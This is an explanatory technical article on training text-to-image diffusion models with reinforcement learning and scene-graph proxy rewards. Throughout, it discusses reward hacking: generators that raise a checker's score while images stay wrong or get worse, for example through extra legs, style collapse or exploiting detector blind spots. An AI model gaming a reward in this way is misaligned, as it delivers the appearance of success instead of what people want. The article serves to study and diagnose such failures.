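# Scene-graph rewards for text-to-image diffusion models, and how such rewards are gamed

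## Text-to-image models, scene graphs and proxy rewards

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 or Google's Nano Banana, produces an image from a written caption, called the prompt. These models draw single objects convincingly, but when a caption names several objects, each with its own colour, number or place, they often get the combination wrong. Researchers have tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. The model draws several images for a caption, an automatic score rates how well each one matches it, and training makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. A scene graph, which breaks a scene into objects, attributes and relations, makes the score more exact because a program can check each part of the caption separately. However, the model learns whatever raises the score, which does not always improve the picture.

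### From noise to an image

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add some amount of random noise to a captioned picture and have a neural network predict the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. After enough training, the network can estimate the noise in almost any noisy image. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the program removes a little of it. A clean picture usually takes some tens of steps. The network receives the caption at every step, so the caption influences the whole process. The same caption produces different pictures from different starting noise.

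Flow-matching models are a close variant of diffusion models. Training blends a picture x₀ with noise x₁ as xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and the network learns the direction x₁ − x₀ in which the blend moves as t grows (Liu, Liu et al., 2025, *Flow-GRPO*). To generate an image, the model starts from noise at t = 1 and follows that direction backwards to t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model used in *Flow-GRPO*, takes 40 steps by default. Autoregressive generators instead build an image as a long sequence of small pieces, predicting each from the caption and the pieces before it.

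The usual training loss for diffusion and flow matching is the squared error between the network's prediction and the target. It has no separate term for how many objects appear in the image. The network learns what "two" or "to the right of" means only as far as those words help it predict the image, and ordinary captions may not help much. In *Generate Any Scene*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that large web-scraped caption datasets mostly describe single objects in coarse terms. They suspect that this lack of structured data limits composition more than the design of the networks does.

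### What goes wrong with compositional prompts

Compositional prompts are captions that name several objects with particular attributes, counts or relations. The usual errors on these prompts are missing objects, swapped attributes, wrong counts and wrong positions. For example, given the caption "a brown dog to the right of a white cat", a model may leave out the cat, make the dog white and the cat brown, draw two cats, or put the dog on the left.

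Some of these faults are far more common than others. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 553 short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, and an object detector scores the images. In the results that Liu and colleagues collect, the diffusion model SDXL drew a single requested object 98% of the time and gave a single object the right colour 85% of the time. It succeeded on only 23% of prompts that asked for two objects, each with its own colour, and on 15% of prompts about relative position. SDXL could produce the colours but could not reliably attach each one to the right object.

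Newer models do much better, but they still often get at least one part of a complex caption wrong. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge images for captions containing three to ten "atoms", their word for a single object, attribute, count or relation. The best model got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the whole captions. If every atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of such captions would be wholly correct, so the compounding of modest error rates explains most of the gap. Some kinds of atom also fail more often than others. Qwen-Image, one of the strongest models in that study, drew the requested objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly relative to each other only 60% of the time.

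By October 2026, recent models were scoring around 90% on GenEval, according to *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), which introduced 801 much harder prompts in response. One describes a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every constraint on 23.9% of the prompts scored. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew its pictures by writing web-page code, reached 40.5%, but its pictures were less attractive. Most of the difficulties with rewards arise because an image can be attractive without being accurate, or the reverse.

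### Scene graphs

The caption about the dog and the cat contains five claims: there is a dog, there is a cat, the dog is brown, the cat is white, and the dog is to the right of the cat. A scene graph represents them as five elements, made up of two objects, two attributes and one relation. The relation is a triple of subject, relation and object, in that order: (dog, right of, cat).

Formally, a scene graph is a pair G = (O, E). O is a set of objects, each consisting of a class and a set of attributes, and E is a set of triples linking them. For the example, O = {(dog, {brown}), (cat, {white})} and E = {(dog, right of, cat)}. Order matters within a triple, since (cat, right of, dog) describes a different picture. It also matters which object each attribute belongs to, since "a white dog to the right of a brown cat" uses the same words as the original caption but yields a different graph.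 A number, as in "three brown dogs", can be included as another attribute.

Here is how five possible images fare against the example graph.

| Image | False elements | Elements correct |
|---|---|---|
| Brown dog to the right of a white cat | none | 5 of 5 |
| Brown dog to the left of a white cat | the triple | 4 of 5 |
| White dog to the right of a brown cat | both attributes | 3 of 5 |
| Brown dog alone | cat, white, the triple | 2 of 5 |
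| Two brown dogs to the right of a white cat | none | 5 of 5 |

The missing cat makes the image fail on three elements, the cat, its color and its position, because an absent animal can be neither white nor to the left of anything. The extra dog doesn't lower the score, because a plain scene graph lists only what must be present. For the same reason, it has no natural way to represent an instruction such as "no dog".

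Scene graphs entered computer vision as a tool for image search. In 2015, a popular search engine returned poor results for queries such as "man holding fish and wearing hat on white boat". *Image Retrieval using Scene Graphs*, by Johnson, Krishna and colleagues, replaced the sentence with a graph of objects, their attributes and their relations, because describing a scene precisely in words takes a paragraph, and software then has to work out which object each "it" refers to. Crowd workers wrote graphs for 5,000 photographs, with over 93,000 objects and 112,000 relations. To score a photograph against a query, the system assigned each object in the graph to a region of the photograph. It multiplied the probabilities that each region showed the right object with the right attributes by the probabilities that each pair of regions stood in the right relation, and kept the highest-scoring assignment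 it could find. The score measured how well a picture matched a structured description, which a reward for image generation also has to measure.

A year later, *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) provided a much larger collection, with annotations for 108,249 images and an average of 21 objects and 18 relations in each. Workers described about 42 regions per image in short phrases. The team extracted a small graph from each phrase and merged these into one graph for the whole image. They also mapped every word to an entry in the dictionary database WordNet, so that "man" and "person" could count as related terms. Comparing two graphs requires a mapping of this kind, because otherwise a "puppy" in one will fail to match a "dog" in the other.

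### Proxy rewards and the two ways they fail

It is hard to specify what people want from an image. The image should match the caption and look right, but what looks right depends on the caption and the person. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of many thousands of images, so developers use a checker, which is a model or program that takes an image and outputs a score. The checker is often a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and answers in text. The checker's score is a proxy reward, a computable stand-in for what people want. The simplest proxy reward built on a scene graph is the share of the graph's elements that the checker marks as correct.

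Reward hacking, also known as over-optimization, occurs when training raises the proxy reward but the true reward, meaning what people actually want, stays the same or falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which the trained system must end up with a lower true reward than the system it started from. By that definition, a generator that now puts the dog on the correct side but gives it plastic-looking fur counts only if the worse fur matters more to people than the correct position. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a system can mix its behaviours at random in any proportion, as an image generator in principle can, then some change will raise the proxy and lower the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all behaviours identically or one of them is constant. The proof does not establish whether training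 will find such a change, or how soon.

Researchers check this with a held-out metric, a score not used in training. Liu and colleagues, for instance, rewarded their model for composition and tracked four separate measures of image quality and human preference on another set of prompts. If the reward rises and the held-out metric falls, something has gone wrong. If both rise, that is weaker evidence that nothing has, because the held-out metric is itself a proxy and may miss the same errors as the reward, so human ratings remain the reference.

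A proxy can fail because the checker misjudges what it is asked about, or because the reward leaves out something people care about. These are checker error and omission. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward, and for a scene-graph reward this gap splits neatly in two:

true reward − proxy reward = (true reward − share of elements actually correct) + (share actually correct − share judged correct)

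The first bracketed term is the error from omission, and the second is checker error. The two can cancel in a single image, which is one reason a good average score is weak evidence that images match their prompts.

Checkers can accept wrong images and reject correct ones. A survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), describes vision-language models that accept "a blue cube and a red sphere" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, or "three apples" for a picture of two. Image generators make the same mistakes, so this kind of checker is least reliable on the skills the reward is meant to teach. Detectors also reject good images. GenEval's detector was trained on ordinary photographs, in which a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it, and it can fail to find a table that a newer model has drawn differently. Kamath and colleagues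 found that GenEval gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while human judges gave it 93.1%. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from 2022, the two scores were within three points. *EPIC* (2026) reports an audit in which GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. Accepting a wrong picture rewards the model for its mistake, while rejecting a correct one probably does less obvious harm by steering the model towards the sort of table the detector can find.

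If the graph omits something that matters, a bad image can score well even when the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose the brown dog stands to the right of the white cat but has five legs. All five elements of the graph are correct, and none of them covers the number of legs, so a perfect checker gives the image full marks. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) shows that GenEval and another popular benchmark often give high scores to distorted images that people rate low. The graph can also omit something the caption asked for, as when the program that turns the caption into a graph drops the word "white".

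Skalse and colleagues illustrate how much a proxy reward can leave out with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher on the proxy and lower for the owner. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner gets one point instead of two. Roughly, an omission is harmless if everything left out matters no more, together, than any one thing the proxy counts. Scene-graph rewards seem unlikely to pass that test, because they leave out anatomy, texture, lighting and style, and few people would give up all of these to get one spatial relation right.

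Checker error and omissions from the checklist call for different repairs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in an experiment on language models, which answered medical and science questions and earned reward for each item on a checklist. To isolate checker error, it had three stronger models grade the same answers against the same checklist. With a weak checker in training, the share of newly credited medical items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%; with a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. To isolate omission, the paper compared judges who used the checklist with judges who did not. Even after training with the strong checker, judges with the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The strong checker had therefore removed much of the checker error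 but had not fixed the omissions. This reasoning isn't specific to text, although the percentages may not carry over to images.

### Three kinds of graph-based reward

Rewards that use the caption's scene graph differ in how they test its elements against the image:

- Comparing two graphs. One program turns the caption into a scene graph, another extracts a graph from the finished image, and the reward measures how far they agree. If the image's graph contains (dog, left of, cat), the caption's triple finds no match.
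- Asking a question per element. A vision-language model looks at the image and answers "Is there a dog?", "Is the cat white?", "Is the dog to the right of the cat?" and so on, and the reward combines the answers.
- Checking elements with detectors. An object detector draws a box around the dog and another around the cat, a second model judges the colour inside each box, and arithmetic on the coordinates of the boxes settles which animal is on the right.

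## How a reward changes a diffusion model

Every graph-based reward gives the training program a single score for each finished image. The program must use that score to update a network that outputs a prediction at each denoising step rather than a finished image. The score arrives only after the last step.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated generation as a series of decisions, like the moves in a game. Their algorithm, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), puts it in the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning:

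- The state is the caption c, the step number t and the current noisy picture xₜ.
- The action is the slightly cleaner picture xₜ₋₁ that the sampler produces next.
- The policy is the probability distribution p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) from which the sampler draws that picture.
- The reward is r(x₀, c) for the finished picture and zero at every earlier step.

Cutting the process into steps solves a problem with probabilities. A policy gradient makes good samples more likely and bad ones less likely, so it needs to know how likely the model was to produce a given sample and how a change in the network's weights would alter that. For a whole image, the probability adds up every sequence of noisy pictures that could have ended in it:

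p(x₀ | c) = ∫ p(x_T) · p(x_T₋₁ | x_T, c) · … · p(x₀ | x₁, c) dx₁ … dx_T

Nobody can compute this integral for a real image generator. A single step is easy, though. The sampler takes a mean μ from the network's prediction and adds Gaussian noise of known size σₜ, so the log-probability of the result is

log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ, c, t)‖² / 2σₜ² + constant

The program has stored both pictures and can rerun the network to get μ. Summing the formula over the steps gives the exact log-probability of the path this image took. The algorithm doesn't need the integral because it averages over paths it has sampled.

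### From a reward to a gradient

DDPO's simpler version uses the score-function gradient, a formula from the early 1990s that also goes by the name REINFORCE:

gradient of the expected reward = average over sampled images of [ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

Each ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would make one step more probable. With a Gaussian step, that change moves the mean μ towards the picture the sampler drew. If the final image scored well, training shifts the network's prediction in the direction the random noise pushed the picture, and if it scored badly, in the opposite direction. Most of these pushes have nothing to do with whether the dog ended up on the right of the cat. Over many images, the irrelevant pushes roughly cancel and the useful ones accumulate, so the method needs a lot of images.

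If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, this formula reinforces every image to some degree, including the bad ones. Black and colleagues therefore subtracted a running mean for each prompt from the reward and divided by the running standard deviation, so that below-average images get a negative reward.

The formula holds only for images drawn with the current weights, so each batch is good for one update. Generating images is expensive, and DDPO's second version reuses them through importance sampling. It multiplies each step's term by the ratio

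ρ = p_new(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

where "old" refers to the weights that generated the image. The correction becomes unreliable once the new weights have drifted far from the old ones. DDPO therefore clips the ratio, so that a step stops contributing once training has moved ρ too far in the direction its reward favours. The allowed band was 1 ± 0.0001, very narrow by the standards of reinforcement learning. Each round produced 256 images with 50 denoising steps apiece, and the program made four updates from them. This version did slightly better than the first, probably because it got more updates from the same images.

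Neither formula contains the derivative of r, so the checker can be a black box that returns only a number. Black and colleagues showed this with rewards that no caption could express, such as an image's JPEG file size. A model rewarded for small files learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what was left. They then used the same algorithm with a vision-language model that scored how well images matched their captions.

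### Reweighting images, and differentiating the checker

Reward-weighted regression is a simpler approach that keeps the usual diffusion training loss. The model generates images, the checker scores them, and the model trains on them with each image's loss weighted by a rescaled exp(βr). A cruder variant trains only on images that score above some threshold. Both treat the whole image as one action, so in theory they need log p(x₀ | c), but the diffusion loss gives only a bound on it.

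On three tasks, Black and colleagues found that DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression for the same number of calls to the checker. They attributed the gap to reward-weighted regression's approximate likelihood. The two methods also differed in how often they collected new images, since reward-weighted regression collected 10,000 per round and DDPO collected 256. Shorter rounds helped reward-weighted regression up to a point, but it never caught up with DDPO. It also mattered that reward-weighted regression's weights are never negative, so a bad image has little influence on training, but nothing pushes the model away from it.

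Other methods train the model using the reward's gradient. If the checker is a differentiable network, backpropagation can compute how each pixel affects the score and carry that information back through the denoising steps to the weights. Each image then provides far more information than a single score would. However, these methods can't use many of the checkers that suit scene graphs. A detector's count of dogs has no useful derivative, because changing one pixel slightly leaves the count the same, and matching two parsed graphs has the same problem. These methods can use a vision-language model's probability of answering "yes", which does have a useful derivative.

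The reward's gradient can also steer each image during generation, without changing the model's weights. Black and colleagues tried this with a predictor of aesthetic scores on the prompt "wolf". Steering raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO raised it to 6.63. Steering took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for ordinary generation.

### Making a flow model random

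DDPO needs random steps, but flow-matching models, which include many of the strongest recent generators, normally take deterministic ones. After drawing its starting noise, such a model follows dxₜ = v dt, where v is the direction the network predicts. Each step has only one possible outcome, so DDPO has no Gaussian to differentiate and can't sample alternatives from a half-finished picture.

Flow-GRPO, the 2025 method of Liu and colleagues, swaps in a random sampler during training:

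dxₜ = [ v + (σₜ² / 2t) · (xₜ + (1 − t)v) ] dt + σₜ dw

Here dw is fresh Gaussian noise and σₜ = a√(t / (1 − t)), with the noise level a set to 0.7. The formula comes from requiring the random and deterministic samplers to produce the same distribution of pictures at every t. This requires the gradient of the log-density of noisy pictures, which for this kind of flow can be calculated from the network's output v as −(xₜ + (1 − t)v) / t.

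The extra term contains xₜ + (1 − t)v, which is the network's estimate of the noise in the current picture. Substituting xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ and v = x₁ − x₀ into this expression leaves x₁, the noise. Since generation runs from t = 1 down to t = 0, dt is negative, so the term removes more of the old noise while σₜ dw replaces it with fresh noise.

Suppose the picture is half image and half noise (t = 0.5), the step length is 0.1 and the network's estimate is perfect. The deterministic sampler would move to 0.6 image and 0.4 noise. The random sampler removes another 0.049 of the old noise, leaving 0.351, and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.1 ≈ 0.221. Because the old and fresh noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.351² + 0.221²) ≈ 0.415. This is close to 0.4, and the gap shrinks with the step length. The network's input therefore still has about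 the amount of noise it was trained to handle at that point, and each step is now a Gaussian with a computable likelihood.

The noise level has to be chosen carefully. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to render text, a = 0.1 slowed learning, 0.7 worked as well as 1.0, and still larger values ruined the images so badly that every reward was zero. Training was less sensitive to the number of steps. They generated training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Ten-step images have blurred details and drifting colours, but training only requires that the better ones can be distinguished from the worse ones. As a side effect, the checker judges lower-quality images during training than users will see.

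### Comparing images within a group

The other half of Flow-GRPO is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training. In place of DDPO's running average for each prompt, it draws a group of images for the prompt, 24 in Flow-GRPO, and compares them with one another. The advantage of image i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

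For example, a model might generate a group of four images for the prompt "a brown dog to the right of a white cat", with each image's reward being the share of scene-graph elements it gets right.

| Image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog alone | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Brown dog alone | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| Brown dog alone, in another pose | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
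| Brown dog to the right of a white cat | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1.67 |

The mean is 0.5. The squared differences are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.

Each image's advantage then applies to every one of its denoising steps. For each step, training maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

averaged over steps and images, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. For the complete picture, with A = 1.67, training raises the probability of each step until ρ passes 1 + ε. The expression is flat beyond that point, so the step stops contributing. For the black dog, with A = −1, training lowers the probability until ρ drops below 1 − ε. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the complete picture has somehow become less likely, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, and the gradient survives to correct the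 mistake.

The two brown dogs have negative advantages, although their colour is right, because the group contains a better picture. If a third brown dog alone replaced the complete picture, the rewards would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean would fall to 0.35, each brown dog would have an advantage of 0.58, and training would make such pictures more likely. Training can therefore make a picture with the same reward more or less likely, depending on the other pictures in its group.

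Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. A checker that is equally harsh on every image of a prompt therefore does no harm. Small random errors can do harm, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies them. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the last image an advantage of 1.73, more than the complete picture got in the table, even though the difference may be noise in the checker. *CANDOR* (2026) notes that Flow-GRPO's code actually divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which mixes many prompts. If that standard deviation were 0.3, the 0.51 image would get an advantage of only 0.025.

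This arithmetic uses only the rewards, not the pictures themselves. If the dog in the complete picture has five legs, the picture's advantage is still 1.67, and training reinforces the steps that drew the fifth leg along with those that drew the cat.

### Prompts on which every image fails

Suppose all four images show the brown dog to the left of the white cat. Each gets four of the five elements right, so every reward is 0.8 and every advantage is zero. The group then affects the weights only through the KL penalty. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the same thing happens when every sample succeeds, and that the usual training curves don't reveal it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, advises logging the share of such groups from the first step and using a reward with a range of values instead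 of pass or fail.

A scene-graph reward gives partial credit, so its scores can vary within a group of images, but it can teach only what differs between those images. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) calculates how often a group in Flow-GRPO contains no success on an all-or-nothing criterion. If the model meets the criterion with probability p, a group of G images contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. For 24 images, that is 29% when p = 5% and 79% when p = 1%. If no image in a group has the requested arrangement of two objects, the group can still teach the model to draw both objects, but not where to put them.

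Zhang and Liu found that, for some skills, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it already does now and then. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO on prompts that were not used in training. On single objects, pairs of objects, counts and colours, one image from the trained model was as good as the best of 4 to 10 from the original, and the original could solve nearly all the prompts within 32 attempts.

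The results for relations were different. The original model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 relation prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", and the trained model got those 31 right 93% of the time. Success on some prompts had carried over to others because the model uses the same weights for all of them. If a model generally ignores the words "left of", what it learns from a prompt it sometimes gets right will also help on prompts it never gets right. Black and colleagues had given the same explanation for improvement on "a dolphin riding a bike", a prompt their original model always failed. They argued that the model would probably never have improved on that prompt if trained on it alone.

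What the model learns from some prompts carries over to others only to a limited extent. The original model drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear, and the model still failed that prompt after training with the KL penalty. Few other prompts could have taught it anything about purple bears. Zhang and Liu also trained a model on relation prompts alone, with 20 kinds of object held out. After 26,000 images it was only slightly better than the original. After 78,000, prompts that the original had failed in all 32 attempts succeeded 45% of the time if both objects had appeared in training, and 14% of the time if neither had. The model was apparently learning to place particular objects more than the relation in general. These were single training runs, and the same detector supplied the reward and judged the results, so part of the gain could come from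 the model learning what the detector accepts.

The choice of prompts matters about as much as the scoring rule in a scene-graph reward. If the model almost never draws a relation, training needs many related prompts, including some easy enough for the model to get right occasionally.

### One reward for many steps

DDPO and Flow-GRPO give every step in generating an image the same advantage, so the step that put a dog on the wrong side gets as much credit as the step that textured its fur. *Towards Better Alignment* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes this as a sparse-reward problem. Adding intermediate rewards is a common remedy in other areas of reinforcement learning, but here the intermediate states are noisy images that a checker can't judge well. The paper's framework, B²-DiffuRL, changes which steps it trains and which images it compares.

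Training begins with only the last few denoising steps, when the picture is nearly finished, and extends backwards in stages until it covers the whole process. At each stage, the program denoises a picture up to the first step being trained, then finishes it several times with different noise. From each set of results, it keeps the best and the worst, provided one has an above-average reward and the other a below-average one. The two share every earlier step, so any difference in reward must come from the steps being trained.

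The branches also share a general look, which Hu and colleagues argue stops the model from learning styles as a shortcut. With prompts such as "a bear washing dishes", DDPO turned everything into cartoons, while B²-DiffuRL mostly kept the original style. On animal prompts, the inception score, which they used to measure diversity, was 1.318 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.289 after DDPO and 1.313 after B²-DiffuRL.

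CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its caption with a single similarity number. On new prompts about positions, the original model scored 0.298, DDPO 0.313 and B²-DiffuRL 0.318. On new prompts about colours, the original scored 0.317, DDPO 0.318 and B²-DiffuRL 0.325. Because CLIPScore was also the training reward, these gains show better optimization but don't establish that more objects ended up in the right place.

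The method may not suit spatial relations. Hu and colleagues say that early steps fix the layout and late steps refine details. A schedule that starts with the last steps therefore trains the layout last, and pictures that branch late will tend to have the dog on the same side. Branching early would help with positions, but more steps after the branch could then have affected the reward.

Other methods keep Flow-GRPO's procedure but distribute the credit unevenly over the denoising steps. One of them, TempFlow-GRPO, has the highest GenEval score among the GRPO variants that *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares. It scored 0.97 after 3,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO scored 0.95 after 5,600.

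### Learning from finished images

By 2026 several methods had stopped storing the denoising path. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of the training method matter by varying the loss, the way of estimating likelihoods and the sampler on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Besides Flow-GRPO's sum over recorded steps, they tried an estimate that needs only the finished image. The program adds noise to the image again, asks the network for the direction, and measures the error:

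log p(x₀) ≈ −average over t and noise of [ w(t) · ‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖² ]

where w(t) is a weight for each noise level. If the network can predict how to denoise an image, the image is one the model considers likely. This is the ordinary flow-matching loss with a minus sign, and its technical name is the evidence lower bound. One random noise level per image was accurate enough in practice.

With this estimate, the model reached 0.95 on GenEval in about 90 GPU hours, 4.6 times faster than Flow-GRPO. The choice of loss hardly mattered, since GRPO and three simpler losses all ended between 0.94 and 0.96 when they used the new estimate and a deterministic sampler. Dropping both the clipping and the division by the standard deviation did no harm.

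Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate is the most important choice, and their timings suggest that it matters mainly because the new estimate works with a deterministic sampler. With a random sampler, the new estimate was only 1.24 times faster than Flow-GRPO. Most of the speedup came from the deterministic sampler, which makes usable images in 10 steps, while their random sampler needed about 40. The older estimate can't be used with a deterministic sampler because it needs random steps. The gain was mainly in speed, since one of their runs with the older estimate also reached 0.95.

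The study gives the starting score as 0.24, which makes the improvement look larger than it was, because that score was measured without classifier-free guidance. This standard technique runs the network both with and without the caption at each step and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. With guidance, the model scores 0.63 before reward training. The trained model no longer needs guidance, which roughly halves the computation for each image.

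These results fit poorly with the 2023 explanation for why reward-weighted regression did badly. Black and colleagues blamed its approximate likelihood, but essentially the same approximation worked best here. The newer methods use more recently generated images and, unlike reward-weighted regression, push the model away from bad ones. Those differences may have mattered more.

DiffusionNFT supports that suspicion. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, do without likelihoods entirely. They subtract the group's mean reward from each image's reward, divide by a scale, clip the result to the range from −1 to 1, and map it to a number q between 0 and 1. The loss for each image is

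q · ‖v⁺ − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + (1 − q) · ‖v⁻ − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

where v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v and v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v. The first term pulls the new prediction v towards the image, and the second pulls a mirrored version of v towards it, which pushes v itself away. An average image has q = 0.5, and the two pulls cancel. With a scale of 0.3, the four images in the earlier example get q = 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. When Zheng and colleagues trained on the good images alone, the model collapsed.

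The same method can get different scores in different papers. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT reaches 0.98 on GenEval within 1,000 training steps, but the design-space study lists it at 0.95. Advantage Weighted Matching multiplies the flow-matching loss on each finished image by that image's advantage. In the survey's figures, it matches Flow-GRPO and trains 8 to 24 times faster, but it scores only 0.89 in the design-space study. Differences of a few hundredths between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

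Six months after the design-space study, several of the same researchers argued for abandoning likelihoods too. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, object that estimated likelihood ratios are biased and noisy. Their loss for each image is

½ [ r · ‖v − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + β · ‖v − v_anchor‖² ]

where r is now a centred reward that can be negative, and v_anchor is, for example, the original model's prediction. The first term pulls the network towards good images and pushes it away from bad ones, and the second keeps it from drifting. They show that DiffusionNFT is a special case, with a particular anchor and a β that depends on the reward. Advantage Weighted Matching follows the same update when the images come from the current weights. The first term is reward-weighted regression with negative weights allowed.

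## Rewards that compare the whole caption with the whole image

Every training method described so far needs a reward for each finished picture. The simplest caption-matching rewards come from a checker that compares the whole caption with the whole picture and returns one number. Graph-based rewards are meant to improve on these scores, which can be high even when a picture has the right objects in the wrong places.

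### One vector for each

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks. One turns a picture into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in one common version, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture's vector is closer in direction to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, made this closeness into a score:

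CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0), with cos(c, v) = c · v / (‖c‖ ‖v‖)

Here c is the caption's vector and v is the image's. The observed cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. In GRPO the factor cancels out of the advantages. Later work often omits it, so the scores of around 0.3 reported for B²-DiffuRL are probably plain cosines.

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to rate captions that software had written for photographs. It agreed with human ratings better than earlier metrics that needed human-written captions for comparison. When one of two captions for a photograph had a wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", CLIPScore was higher for the correct caption 87.2% of the time. It also takes little compute, scoring about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on a consumer graphics card.

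Relations are much harder. Let c₁ and c₂ be the caption vectors for "a dog to the right of a cat" and "a cat to the right of a dog", and let v be a picture's vector, with all vectors scaled to length one. The difference between the two captions' scores is then proportional to v · (c₁ − c₂). The captions share all their words, so c₁ and c₂ are nearly the same and c₁ − c₂ is small. To get the order right, v · (c₁ − c₂) must be positive when the dog is on the right and negative when it is on the left. CLIP's training does little to encourage this, because the model only has to separate a picture's caption from the captions of other pictures, and those almost always mention different things.

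*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured the problem with 400 puzzles. Each has two pictures and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". CLIP scored the right picture higher for both captions in 10.5% of the puzzles, compared with 88.5% for people and 25% for random guessing. CLIP did worse than guessing because it often scored the same picture higher under both captions, which always fails the puzzle. Choosing between pictures for a given caption is the relevant test for a reward, since GRPO ranks several pictures under one caption.

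More recent encoders have not solved this. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested ten encoders, including Google's SigLIP 2, on 118,287 photographs. For a query such as "a dog to the left of a sofa", it compared a correct photograph with others that showed the same two kinds of object the other way round. Depending on the encoder, the correct photograph scored higher 51.0% to 52.7% of the time, and the largest SigLIP 2 model was at the top of that range.

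*Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reverses the test, pairing one photograph with two captions that swap the objects. For left-right relations, CLIP scored the true caption higher 49.6% of the time and SigLIP 2 did so 50.0% of the time. Both models encode the image and caption separately, but that doesn't fully explain the result. BLIP processes the two together, and its matching scores were higher for the true caption only 50% to 51% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model answering in chat, was correct 89.7% of the time.

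A picture's vector can contain information about left and right that comparing it with captions fails to recover. An image encoder computes features for each small patch of the picture, then pools them into one vector. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou subtracted the vector of each photograph's mirror image from the vector of the original, leaving only what changes when left and right are swapped. On clean photographs of two objects, a simple classifier trained on this difference could tell left from right 77% to 99% of the time. But when they searched a million captions for a pair that would separate left from right, they found none that did much better than chance for nine of the ten encoders.

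The researchers also made pictures by pasting two objects onto a plain background and rotating their arrangement in quarter turns. The pooled vector still showed almost perfectly whether the objects lay side by side or one above the other. But for nine of the encoders, the patch features showed which object was on which side and the pooled vector no longer did.

Training on more captions about position did not help either. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch, some only on captions that stated a true spatial relation, and the models averaged 50.0% accuracy on left and right.

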